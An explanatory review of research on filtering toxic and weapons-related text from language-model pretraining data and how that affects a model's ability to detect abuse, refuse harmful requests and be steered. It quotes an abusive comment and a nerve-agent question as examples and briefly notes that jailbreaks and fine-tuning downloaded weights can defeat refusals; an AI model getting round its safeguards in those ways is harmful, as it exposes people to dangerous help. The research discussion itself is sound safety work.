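# Filtering harmful pretraining data and its effect on models' ability to recognize and refuse harm

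## What is filtered, and what it means for a model to recognize harm

Pretraining filters are rules or classifiers that remove text from a language model's training corpus before training. Developers use them to remove spam, duplicates and text they regard as harmful, such as abuse, slurs, pornography and, more recently, technical writing that could help someone build a weapon. Developers reason that a model reproduces the patterns in its corpus, so removing this text should make the model less likely to produce it.

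Experiments since 2023 have complicated this. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a finding that toxicity filters make a model less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it. A model that cannot tell abuse from ordinary speech is harder to train to respond well to abuse, so filtering may interfere with later safety training. There is less evidence on weapons knowledge, and some of it suggests the opposite.

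Two pieces of text are used as examples in this section. One is a comment under a news article: "Nobody wants you here, you worthless idiot." The other is a question to a chatbot: "How can I make a nerve agent from chemicals I can buy?"

### From web page to chatbot

Developers usually clean a corpus in the order Wang and colleagues describe, discarding low-quality pages first, then duplicates, then toxic text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) distinguishes toxicity filters that work by web address, by word list and by classifier. Address filters drop every page from a blacklisted site. Word lists are crude. One rule deletes any document that contains any word from a public list of obscenities. That rule could well keep the comment about the worthless idiot, which contains no obscenity, and could easily delete a page of sex education.

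A classifier gives each document a score instead. The best-known example is Perspective API, a commercial detector that defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats the score as a probability, because the detector's makers had calibrated it that way, and labels a text toxic if its score exceeds 0.5. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists usual cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 for several other common detectors.

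The filter removes text that scores above a threshold, T. A comment that scores 0.83 is removed if T is 0.5 and kept if T is 0.9. Lowering T removes more text, and a low enough T also removes the moderator's handbook that quotes the comment to explain what is wrong with it. Some developers instead choose what share of text to remove, which determines the threshold. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, describes a filter that scores documents in nine languages and removes the most toxic 5% in each, so the threshold can differ between languages.

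No threshold separates the two kinds of text cleanly. Engineers measure the errors with precision (P), the share of removed documents that belong to the target, and recall (R), the share of target documents that the filter catches. A common compromise is the threshold that maximizes F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. In *DETER* (2026), which uses medicine as its test subject, that threshold would still have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus.

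The scores are also open to dispute. When Gehman and colleagues judged texts by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by a language model. They also cite research showing that detectors overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Any effect of filtering therefore comes from removing text that only roughly matches what a reader would call harmful.

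For the chemistry question, a developer wants to delete the paper or manual that answers it, since the question itself teaches a model almost nothing dangerous. A word list alone would also catch newspaper reports about chemical attacks, which name the same substances, and this is one reason to combine methods. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined a word list with a classifier to filter for biological threats. Documents with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining corpus, went to the classifier, which scored each one and used a threshold to decide whether to remove it.

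It is hard to tell how closely commercial filters resemble these. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies for filtering harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues complained that the frontier developers who mention such filters do not say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

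Pretraining then uses the remaining text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), to train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. It supplies a likely second half of the comment when given the first, and it may follow the chemistry question with an answer or with five more exam-style questions.

Developers then fine-tune the base model on example requests paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions. Refusal training is a further round of fine-tuning in which the good answer to a certain class of requests is to decline. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, training models to answer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and everyday requests normally. Without the everyday requests,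 a model could do well in training by refusing everything. Refusal training can build only on distinctions that the base model learned in pretraining or that the refusal examples supply, so filtering the pretraining data could affect it.

### Four abilities

Saying that a model "recognizes harm" can mean that it avoids producing harmful text, that it classifies harmful text correctly when asked, that its internal activity differs between harmful and harmless text regardless of what it outputs, or that it declines harmful requests. The debate over filtering often fails to distinguish these meanings.

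To measure what a model produces, researchers sample from it. Gehman and colleagues gave each model the opening half of a sentence, drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and scored them with Perspective. They reported the average of the worst score among the 25, and how often at least one continuation reached 0.5. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at least one did so 88% of the time after toxic openings and 48% of the time after harmless ones. Repeated sampling works well for insults, where one bad sentence is a failure, but less well for the chemistry question, where an answer does harm only if it is correct. Researchers therefore test for knowledge there, often with multiple-choice exams. But on the four-option biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they had to build stricter versions before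 they could take a low score to mean ignorance.

To test classification, researchers show the model a comment and ask whether it is toxic. They usually fine-tune the model on labelled examples first, then measure its accuracy on new ones. The same test works for a set of chemistry questions, some dangerous and some from homework.

Internal separation calls for a linear probe. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations; in Rathi and Radford's largest models the list has 2,048 entries. Call it *h*. A probe computes

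p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples, leaves the model itself untouched, and checks whether p comes out high for harmful text and low for the rest on examples held back. Because the probe is so simple, success means that the activations already carry the distinction in an accessible form. It does not mean that the model's behaviour depends on it. Failure is ambiguous too, since the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum picks up.

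Measuring refusal requires both the share of harmful requests that a model declines and the share of harmless requests that it declines. Rathi and Radford used another language model to classify answers to unseen questions as refusals or non-refusals, separately for health questions and everyday requests. A high refusal rate on health questions means little if the rate on everyday requests is nearly as high, a problem called over-refusal.

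None of these guarantees the others. Gehman and colleagues found toxic text in the web corpora behind both GPT-2, which readily produced more of it, and RoBERTa, which developers have since turned into a toxicity detector. Exposure to abuse is therefore compatible with both writing it and detecting it. A model that has seen very little abuse might write politely for that reason, yet be unable to label the comment a moderator submits. Base models generally show that separation can exist without refusal. A probe may find a clear difference between the nerve-agent question and a question about baking soda, but the model hasn't been trained to act on it. After refusal training, the same model may decline the question but still know the answer, and give it to someone who words the request cleverly enough (a jailbreak). A model can also decline the question without knowing any chemistry, because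 the words "nerve agent" are enough warning. It would need to know some chemistry to recognize the harm if the question named only an obscure precursor and asked how to improve the yield.

### Manner and knowledge

The comment is harmful because of its manner and intent, while an answer to the chemistry question would be harmful because of its content. The comment contains no information, and all of its words also appear in innocent sentences, such as "idiot" in a novel or "nobody wants you here" in a memoir about bullying. A polite, neutral, well-referenced synthesis route is as dangerous as a sneering one, perhaps more so.

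What a filter removes affects how a model recognizes harm. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained without toxic documents has still seen the tokens in them, but in other contexts, so it still has to judge subtle differences in context to tell toxic text from harmless text. If a filter removes a whole field, the field's vocabulary is also unfamiliar, and a model might recognize the forbidden subject simply because it looks unlike anything from training. They offer this as a likely mechanism.

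O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, and knowledge, meaning precise facts that come from a small subset of documents. They suspect that a model sometimes needs exposure to harmful material to resist a propensity, but that this does not apply to knowledge. They call this speculation, and they arrived at it after seeing results that otherwise seemed to conflict. The distinction is also not always clear. A threat that includes the victim's address is harmful both as a threat and for the information it reveals, and recognizing a racist remark in coded language requires knowing the code.

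### Two intuitions

The worry behind the debate is that a model may need to know about something to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford credit this worry to Jeff Wu's blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). Wu imagines a developer who wants an anti-racist language model and deletes every racist document from its training data. A user then asks the model for an essay defending an overtly racist thesis. The model has seen plenty of essays and plenty of statements somewhat like the thesis, so it may well combine them, and the deletion has not settled how it should respond. Wu would rather keep the documents, using pretraining to teach knowledge and fine-tuning to teach behaviour, such as arguing against the thesis. He compares this to raising a child, who should learn about racism and how to combat it rather than be sheltered from it, though he calls the analogy very imperfect.

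Wu acknowledges that fine-tuning is more work because it requires good examples, probably people to write or check them, and hard decisions about what the model should say. He still predicts that it will compare better with filtering as models improve, because better models will infer the intent behind a racist essay without having read one and will need fewer examples to learn the values a developer wants. He has no strong opinion on what developers should do now, but he agrees that pretraining data "clearly needs improvement". He also says that his job includes work on fine-tuning.

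The post reports no experiment, and it supports the worry less directly than the citation suggests. Wu predicts that filters will fail because models will learn the unwanted thing anyway. Rathi and Radford describe nearly the reverse, that a filter will succeed and leave the model too ignorant to refuse. Only the analogy of the sheltered child directly supports that worry. Wu's case also concerns intent, where a capable model can reconstruct the missing material from its surroundings. He says the principles apply more broadly, but a model can guess a thesis much more easily than a synthesis route.

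The opposite intuition is that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that worked on the biology filter, argues that a model that never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses. Refusals are easier to defeat. Jailbreaks bypass them, and anyone who can download a model's weights can remove them by fine-tuning, sometimes by accident. If the model lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it the subject.

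However, filtering works only if the filter catches nearly all of the relevant text and the user doesn't supply the missing information. EleutherAI found that filtered models could still use dangerous material when the prompt contained it. Filtering also doesn't determine how a model responds when asked about what it lacks. Rathi and Radford want even a model without the knowledge to refuse, because its output would otherwise be unpredictable, and a confident wrong answer about nerve agents would be a bad response.

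The two intuitions need not conflict for the chemistry question. The recipe appears in technical papers, while newspapers and history books explain that nerve agents are weapons, so a careful filter could remove the papers and keep the rest. This separation is much harder for the comment, because the examples of abuse that the developer wants to suppress are also the main material from which a model can learn what abuse looks like.

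## Toxicity detection after toxic text is filtered out

Research on filtering toxic text first focused on models' output. In 2021, three research groups reported methods that made a language model's output less toxic by the usual automatic measures. Two of the groups also found that their models had become worse at predicting ordinary text by or about minority groups. The first large test of how filtering affects toxicity detection followed in 2023, and later papers still cite it for that effect.

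### The 2021 studies

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a public corpus of English web pages. They filtered the corpus by removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and the strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. On Gehman and colleagues' test of toxic output, the model trained on unfiltered data produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of toxic prompts and 44% of harmless ones. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, the rates were 41% and 17%.

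Human raters agreed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text. They also found that, after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were harmless. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the Perspective score further might not have made the text less toxic to a reader.

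Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text in general. The strictest filter cut accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. It also raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised loss more on those about women. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted worse, than on tweets in White-aligned English.

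Welbl and colleagues also took an early measurement of detection. A linear probe trained to tell toxic text from harmless text reached an F1 of 0.78 on the unfiltered model and 0.73 on the model filtered at 0.05. They called the drop modest and discussed it only briefly. It is hard to interpret because the filter had removed 78% of the documents and made the whole model weaker, so the probe might have done worse even if the missing text had been unrelated to toxicity.

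Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reached a similar conclusion about minority groups by testing four ways to detoxify a finished model, GPT-2 medium. Wang and colleagues list the paper as evidence about detoxifying training datasets, which is misleading because Xu and colleagues did not filter a pretraining corpus. The four methods were further training on harmless comments, two methods that steer the model's word choices away from toxicity as it writes, and generating ten outputs and keeping the least toxic. One of the steering methods doubled the model's perplexity (another measure of how badly it predicts text) on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

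Xu and colleagues argue that methods trained on labelled comments learn to treat African-American English and identity words as signs of toxicity. Annotators who don't know the dialect often misjudge it as toxic, and a lot of real abuse names the group it targets. A pretraining filter built on such labels can delete harmless text for the same reason, which fits the pattern Welbl and colleagues found.

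The third group built its filter from a language model. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote "trigger phrases", short statements typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. They then used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compute the probability that each phrase would follow the opening of each document. A high probability suggests that the document expresses similar views. They applied a word list, removed the documents with the highest probabilities, and trained 355-million-parameter models on the rest. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these models produced less toxic text and did slightly worse on two standard benchmarks.

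Ngo and colleagues had eleven of their co-workers label a sample of documents by hand. Of the documents that the method proposed to remove, 9.4% were harmful. Another 5.9% were either counterspeech, which argues against harmful views, or expository text, which discusses them without promoting them, such as an encyclopedia entry on the history of racism. Most of the rest were harmless. So for every ten harmful documents, the filter would also have removed about six that explain or oppose the harm. A model could plausibly learn from these documents what is wrong with the harmful ones, although Ngo and colleagues did not test detection.

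If removing abusive text from pretraining weakens detection, adding more should improve it. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued the pretraining of BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, on about 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They then fine-tuned the original and retrained models on three sets of labelled tweets and compared their macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes. Mean macro F1 over five runs rose from 0.727 to 0.765 on abusive language and from 0.480 to 0.516 on hate speech against migrants and women. On general offensive language, it rose from 0.803 to 0.809, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

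The retrained model detected toxic text better, but it also completed sentences beginning "women are" with insults, which the original very rarely did. It is less clear that the abuse caused the improvement, because the new text was also informal social media writing, and only 17% of the messages contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms. Training on ordinary Reddit comments might also have made BERT better at classifying tweets, but Caselli and colleagues did not train a model on those for comparison. The improvement also did not always carry over between datasets. After fine-tuning on the hate-speech tweets, the retrained model did worse than the original on the other two datasets.

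### The 2023 pretraining experiment

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the corpus's age, sources, quality or toxicity one at a time. For the toxicity experiments, they used C4 without the word-list filter its creators had applied, and the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include web pages, books, research papers, court filings and computer code.

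The researchers scored every document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried filtering with C4's original list of obscene words. On C4 only, they tried an inverse filter that removed documents scoring below 0.06, the least toxic 8% of the corpus. This slightly raised the share of toxic documents.

These thresholds are not comparable with the ones from 2021. Longpre and colleagues removed 39% of C4 at T = 0.3, whereas Welbl and colleagues removed only 15% at 0.2, which should be the stricter threshold. This is partly because Welbl and colleagues used a copy of C4 that had already lost many of its worst pages to word-list filtering.

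To measure toxicity identification, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on three labelled datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive statements and the stereotypes they imply. ToxiGen covers subtle and implicit toxicity towards minority groups. DynaHate covers several types of hate speech, such as dehumanization and derogation. Its creators collected it in rounds, using examples designed to fool a classifier. The researchers used the test sets from the third and fourth rounds, so each model received four test scores across the three datasets. Fine-tuning on each dataset ran for 10,000 steps of 128 examples. Every model had the same fine-tuning, so any systematic difference between them should come from pretraining.

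The scores are AUC-ROC values, not percentages of correct answers. AUC-ROC is the chance, expressed here as a percentage, that the model gives a higher toxicity score to a randomly chosen toxic text than to a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50. For example, the model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the comment about the worthless idiot a higher score than a remark about the weather.

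They tested toxic generation without fine-tuning the models. They sampled continuations of toxic prompts, harmless prompts, and prompts about gender, race and religion, then counted how often Perspective scored the result at 0.5 or above.

The last two columns of the table below show average percentage changes from the unfiltered model on the same corpus. A negative number means worse performance for identification and less toxic output for generation.

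| Corpus and filter | Data kept (%) | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Change in identification (%) | Change in toxic generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, inverse filter | 92.2 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| C4, unfiltered | 100.0 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C4, T = 0.95 | 97.7 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
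| C4, T = 0.9 | 94.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| C4, T = 0.7 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| C4, T = 0.5 | 75.8 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| C4, T = 0.3 | 60.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| C4, word list | 78.6 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8 | −25.6 |
| Pile, unfiltered | 100.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
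| Pile, T = 0.95 | 99.1 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Pile, T = 0.9 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 83.7 | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Pile, T = 0.7 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 82.7 | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Pile, T = 0.5 | 80.7 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Pile, T = 0.3 | 60.1 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Pile, word list | 70.7 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 82.4 | −1.6 | −28.0 |

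On both corpora, each lower threshold reduces average toxicity identification, and toxic generation also falls once the threshold T drops below 0.95. For most of the range, the tradeoff looks favourable for a developer who mainly wants polite output. Filtering C4 at 0.5 reduces identification by 1.8% and toxic generation by 35%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces toxic generation by another 17 percentage points but nearly triples the loss in identification.

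### What the 5.2% consists of

The largest fall in the table, 5.2%, is the one that most needs explaining. It is the average of four relative changes between unfiltered C4 and C4 at T = 0.3:

- Social Bias Frames: (89.4 − 91.2) / 91.2 = −1.97%
- ToxiGen: (90.2 − 91.1) / 91.1 = −0.99%
- DynaHate round 3: (82.1 − 89.0) / 89.0 = −7.75%
- DynaHate round 4: (75.6 − 84.2) / 84.2 = −10.21%

These add up to −20.92%, and a quarter of that is −5.23%.

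DynaHate round 4 alone accounts for about half of the fall, and the two DynaHate rounds together account for 86%. In round 4, the share of pairs that the model ranked wrongly rose by more than half, from 15.8% to 24.4%. A platform would notice that increase, but it might well not notice the one on ToxiGen, where the share rose from 8.9% to 9.8%.

The average also counts DynaHate twice, once for round 3 and once for round 4. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned once per dataset, so both scores probably come from the same fine-tuned model, and one unlucky run would have lowered both. Giving each of the three datasets equal weight reduces the fall to about 4.0%.

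Longpre and colleagues do not explain why filtering lowers performance on DynaHate but hardly changes it on ToxiGen. Perspective may detect open hostility more easily than veiled hostility. The filter would then remove the kind of text in DynaHate and leave much of the subtler kind in ToxiGen. But DynaHate's examples are also meant to be difficult, so a simpler explanation may be that a weaker model's performance drops sooner on a harder test.

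At T = 0.3, the filter removed 40% of the Pile, almost exactly the same share as of C4, but identification fell by only 2.7%, and the share of wrongly ranked pairs in DynaHate round 4 rose from 15.9% to 18.7%. Toxic generation also fell less than on C4. Perhaps the filter left more of the relevant material in the Pile because its sources are more varied. The 5.2% drop is the worst result, from one corpus at one threshold, and a more typical drop is about 1% to 3%.

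### Less toxic text, or less text

A filter at T = 0.3 removes 39% of the corpus, including a great deal of text that isn't abusive. Losing that much data might make any model worse at a difficult classification task, whatever the text was about.

Longpre and colleagues list the same amount of training, 88,064 steps or about 185 billion tokens, for every model of this size. Training on the smaller corpus therefore used each remaining document about 1.6 times as often. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that training on a whole corpus up to four times does only trivial harm compared with using new text. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain much of the fall, but the loss of variety might.

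Longpre and colleagues' experiments with quality filters are more informative because they show that removing a lot of text does not necessarily damage toxicity detection. These filters use a classifier that Google had used for PaLM, one of its language models, and they remove documents that do not resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest quality filter removed 54% of C4, compared with 39% for the strictest toxicity filter, yet toxicity identification rose by 1.8%.

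Quality filtering is an imperfect control because the remaining text is better on average, and that improvement might outweigh the loss of the removed text. The quality filters may also have raised the share of toxic text. Models trained on the filtered corpora generated 7% to 11% more toxic text, and Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents tend to score higher on quality than mildly toxic ones. They point to books, which are well edited but also contain strong language and sex. If the filters did raise the share of toxic text, the quality results support the idea that exposure to it helps detection. However, when they removed the highest-quality documents instead, toxic generation rose by 9.7% while identification fell by 0.9%, so an increase in toxic generation does not always come with better identification.

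The Pile allows a closer comparison, because the researchers also removed its sources one at a time. Removing the code and mathematics left 80.9% of the data and raised toxicity identification by 0.2%, while the toxicity filter at T = 0.5 left 80.7% and lowered it by 1.6%. Removing biomedical papers or academic papers, each more than a tenth of the corpus, barely changed identification. Removing the books, only 7% of the corpus, lowered identification by 1.3%. Removing OpenWeb, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts that also makes up 7% of the corpus, lowered it by 1.5%. The effect evidently depends on which text is removed, and Longpre and colleagues found the most toxic text in books and web pages.

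Books and web pages are also where a model sees the widest range of ordinary English, and code contains very little of it. Removing the books also lowered the models' scores on question answering, a task unrelated to abuse. Toxicity filtering of C4 lowered average question-answering scores too, by 2.0 at T = 0.5 and by 2.7 at T = 0.3, though Longpre and colleagues concede that the smaller amount of data may be the reason. These figures are on a different scale from the ones for identification, so they cannot be subtracted from them, but they suggest that part of the lost detection is a general loss of ability.

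The study did not include a model trained after removing the same amount of non-toxic English text at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a later study of models trained on a very small corpus, included this kind of control for other outcomes. It reports that deleting every toxic sentence, 3.4% of the corpus, made a model less biased and slightly worse at general tasks. Deleting an equal number of non-toxic sentences lowered general performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. The general loss therefore came from having less text, while the larger drop in bias came from losing toxic text in particular. Toxicity detection could follow either pattern, and finding out which would require the same comparison.

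The inverse filter seems to avoid the problem, since it removes text and identification still improves. Longpre and colleagues firmly recommend that developers who care about toxicity identification apply inverse filters on purpose, but the evidence comes from one model trained on one corpus. Removing the least toxic 8% of documents can raise the toxic share by a factor of at most 1.08, a small change in exposure. The same filter raised average question-answering scores by 1.7. The removed documents may have been poor training text, such as boilerplate, in which case a gain on toxicity tests would be expected and would be weak evidence about the effect of toxic text.

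### How much could be noise

Training a model of this size from scratch is expensive, and Longpre and colleagues describe their experiments as single-shot. They do not report how much the identification scores vary across repeated runs. However, they give scores for unfiltered C4 twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters. The two sets of scores should agree, so any difference between them is an unintended measure of that variation.

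| Test on unfiltered C4 | Beside the toxicity filters | Beside the quality filters |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 93.1 |
| ToxiGen | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| DynaHate round 3 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| DynaHate round 4 | 84.2 | 83.5 |

They differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames, and the paper gives no reason. A second round of fine-tuning could produce such a gap. The gap is slightly larger than the 1.8-point fall on that test at T = 0.3, so the Social Bias Frames result is weak evidence. The falls of 0.7% and 0.9% at the two mildest thresholds on C4 are also too small to trust on their own.

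The larger results depend less on which set of unfiltered scores is used as the baseline. With the second set, the fall at T = 0.3 is 5.1% instead of 5.2%, and the gain from the inverse filter is 1.5% instead of 1.4%. However, the inverse filter's biggest improvement over the first baseline, on Social Bias Frames, nearly disappears with the second, while its improvement on DynaHate grows.

Average identification falls at each of the five thresholds on C4 and at each of the five on the Pile. Noise would rarely produce such a consistent pattern, so this is also good evidence that heavier filtering lowers identification. However, it can't separate the effect of losing toxic text from the effect of losing text in general, since both losses grow as T falls.

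The paper's caption for the quality-filter scores states that quality filtering decreases a model's ability to identify toxicity. This is almost certainly a slip, because the scores show an increase at three of the four thresholds and the paper reports an increase elsewhere.

The generation figures have another weakness, which is that Perspective was used both to filter the documents and to score the output. A model could therefore score better by avoiding anything Perspective rates as toxic, including harmless mentions of minorities. The human ratings that Welbl and colleagues collected suggest that most of the improvement is real, but that the final reductions in score may not be. Longpre and colleagues add that Perspective's owners can change the system without notice, which makes the results hard to reproduce exactly.

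### From classification to refusal

Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity classification after fine-tuning, but they did not train any model to refuse requests. A model can have either ability without the other, so the 5.2% fall in identification does not show whether, or by how much, refusals would fall. At most, the experiment suggests that filtering may weaken one of the abilities that refusal training could draw on.

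Longpre and colleagues also did not test how well a filtered model identifies toxicity when prompted to do so without fine-tuning, which is how many people now use language models as moderators. They suspect the results would correlate strongly with those after fine-tuning. The deficit from filtering could be larger or smaller without fine-tuning. It might be larger because fine-tuning on more than a million labelled examples gives a model plenty of opportunity to make up for what it missed in pretraining.

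Later papers have cited the finding more often than they have tested it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* cites it for toxicity classification, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites it for both classification and question answering. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication on larger models. The numbers are therefore best read as 2023 results for models that are very small by current standards.

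Longpre and colleagues do not report how the effect of toxicity filtering varies with model size. Filtering might harm a larger model less, since it may be able to work out what abuse is from fewer examples, much as Wu predicted for racist essays. But when Longpre and colleagues varied the age of the pretraining data, a mismatch in age between pretraining and test data hurt their 1.5-billion-parameter models more than their 20-million-parameter models, and fine-tuning on suitable data did not remove the effect.

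Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize toxicity identification over reducing toxic generation during pretraining. Other methods, such as instruction tuning or steering the model as it writes, can reduce toxic output later, but fine-tuning had not restored the lost ability to identify toxicity. The advice assumes that those later methods work well on a model trained on a lot of abusive text, which Longpre and colleagues did not test. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested this by adding known amounts of text from the forum 4chan to C4 and then trying to control the resulting models.

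## Toxic training text, internal representations and control

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the 4chan experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* because they thought more abuse in pretraining could make a model easier to control, even though it also makes the model more abusive before any attempt to control it. Their argument was geometric: a language model has to represent many features of a text, such as its language, subject and tone, with a limited set of numbers. If abuse is rare in training, they argued, the model may represent it poorly, mixed up with unrelated features, and a developer who later tries to suppress abuse will disturb those features too.

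### When features share a direction

Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a model's activations. In a hypothetical model with only two activations per token, each token's activations mark a point on a plane. One direction on the plane might stand for toxicity, and the further the point lies along it, the more toxic the text. A second feature's direction can be perpendicular to the first, so the two features don't interfere. A third direction cannot be perpendicular to both, so it has to overlap with at least one. Researchers call this crowding of features superposition.

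Steering a model away from toxicity also changes any feature whose direction overlaps with the toxicity direction. In its simplest form, steering subtracts a multiple α of the toxicity direction v from the activations. If another feature has direction u, and both directions have length 1, steering lowers that feature's reading by α(v · u). Here v · u is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the reading doesn't change if the cosine is 0. If the cosine is 0.8, steering with α = 10 lowers the reading by 8.

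Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

They ignore the sign because a feature that points the opposite way suffers just as much interference.

If a model spaces three features evenly on a plane, their lines are 60 degrees apart and each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 20 degrees apart, the third can be 80 degrees from both. Its entanglement falls to 0.17, while theirs rises to 0.94. A model can therefore reduce the entanglement of some features by increasing that of others. Training reduces the average prediction error over the whole corpus, so it should favour features that come up often. Confusing a feature that matters in one document in ten thousand raises the average error very little.

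A result called the Welch bound limits how clean the whole arrangement can be. For N features in M dimensions, with N larger than M, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

The bound comes from adding up squared overlaps. Over all ordered pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself, the squares must total at least N²/M. With 12 features in 4 dimensions, that is 144/4 = 36. The 12 pairs of a feature with itself contribute 12, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 pairs. Their average square is therefore at least 24/132, or 0.18, so the largest overlap must be at least the square root of that, 0.43. With 12 features, the largest overlap is always above 0.43, because reaching it exactly would require every pair of lines to be the same angle apart, and four dimensions have room for at most six such lines.

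In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with four dimensions for carrying information between layers. The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, simple generators that step through the same four symbols, each in its own order. Each chain produces four distinct sequences, one for each starting symbol, and the researchers counted each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12. They varied how much data one of the chains supplied, trained ten networks on each mixture, and used probes to estimate the direction of each feature.

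When the chain supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the other features' average of about 0.8. The toy setup resembles abusive language in one way: the chains use the same symbols in different combinations, much as an insult can consist entirely of innocent words. But even the well-represented features had nearly twice the theoretical minimum entanglement, so these networks were far from spacing their features evenly. The experiment shows that rarity can cause entanglement. It doesn't establish how rare toxic text would have to be in a real language model, which has many more dimensions and an unknown number of features.

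### How much exposure is enough

The evidence on how the amount of training data affects a model's representations is better for facts than for toxicity. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as those between a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they fitted a single linear map from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. They tested the map by using it to edit representations, for example changing that of Miles Davis so that the model would predict that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that worked is the relation's causality score.

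They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training text. These counts correlated with the causality scores (r = 0.82) more strongly than counts of subjects or answers alone. In OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, relations had average scores above 0.9 once their subject-answer pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made no difference whether a model reached the threshold early or late in pretraining.

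These edits resemble steering, so the results support the idea that exposure makes a feature easier to control. However, the results are correlational because Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, and relations that people write about often may also be simpler. Merullo and colleagues also found that a model can perform a task without a good linear representation. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average and only 44% of the edits worked. If toxicity behaves similarly, filtering could impair control more than detection.

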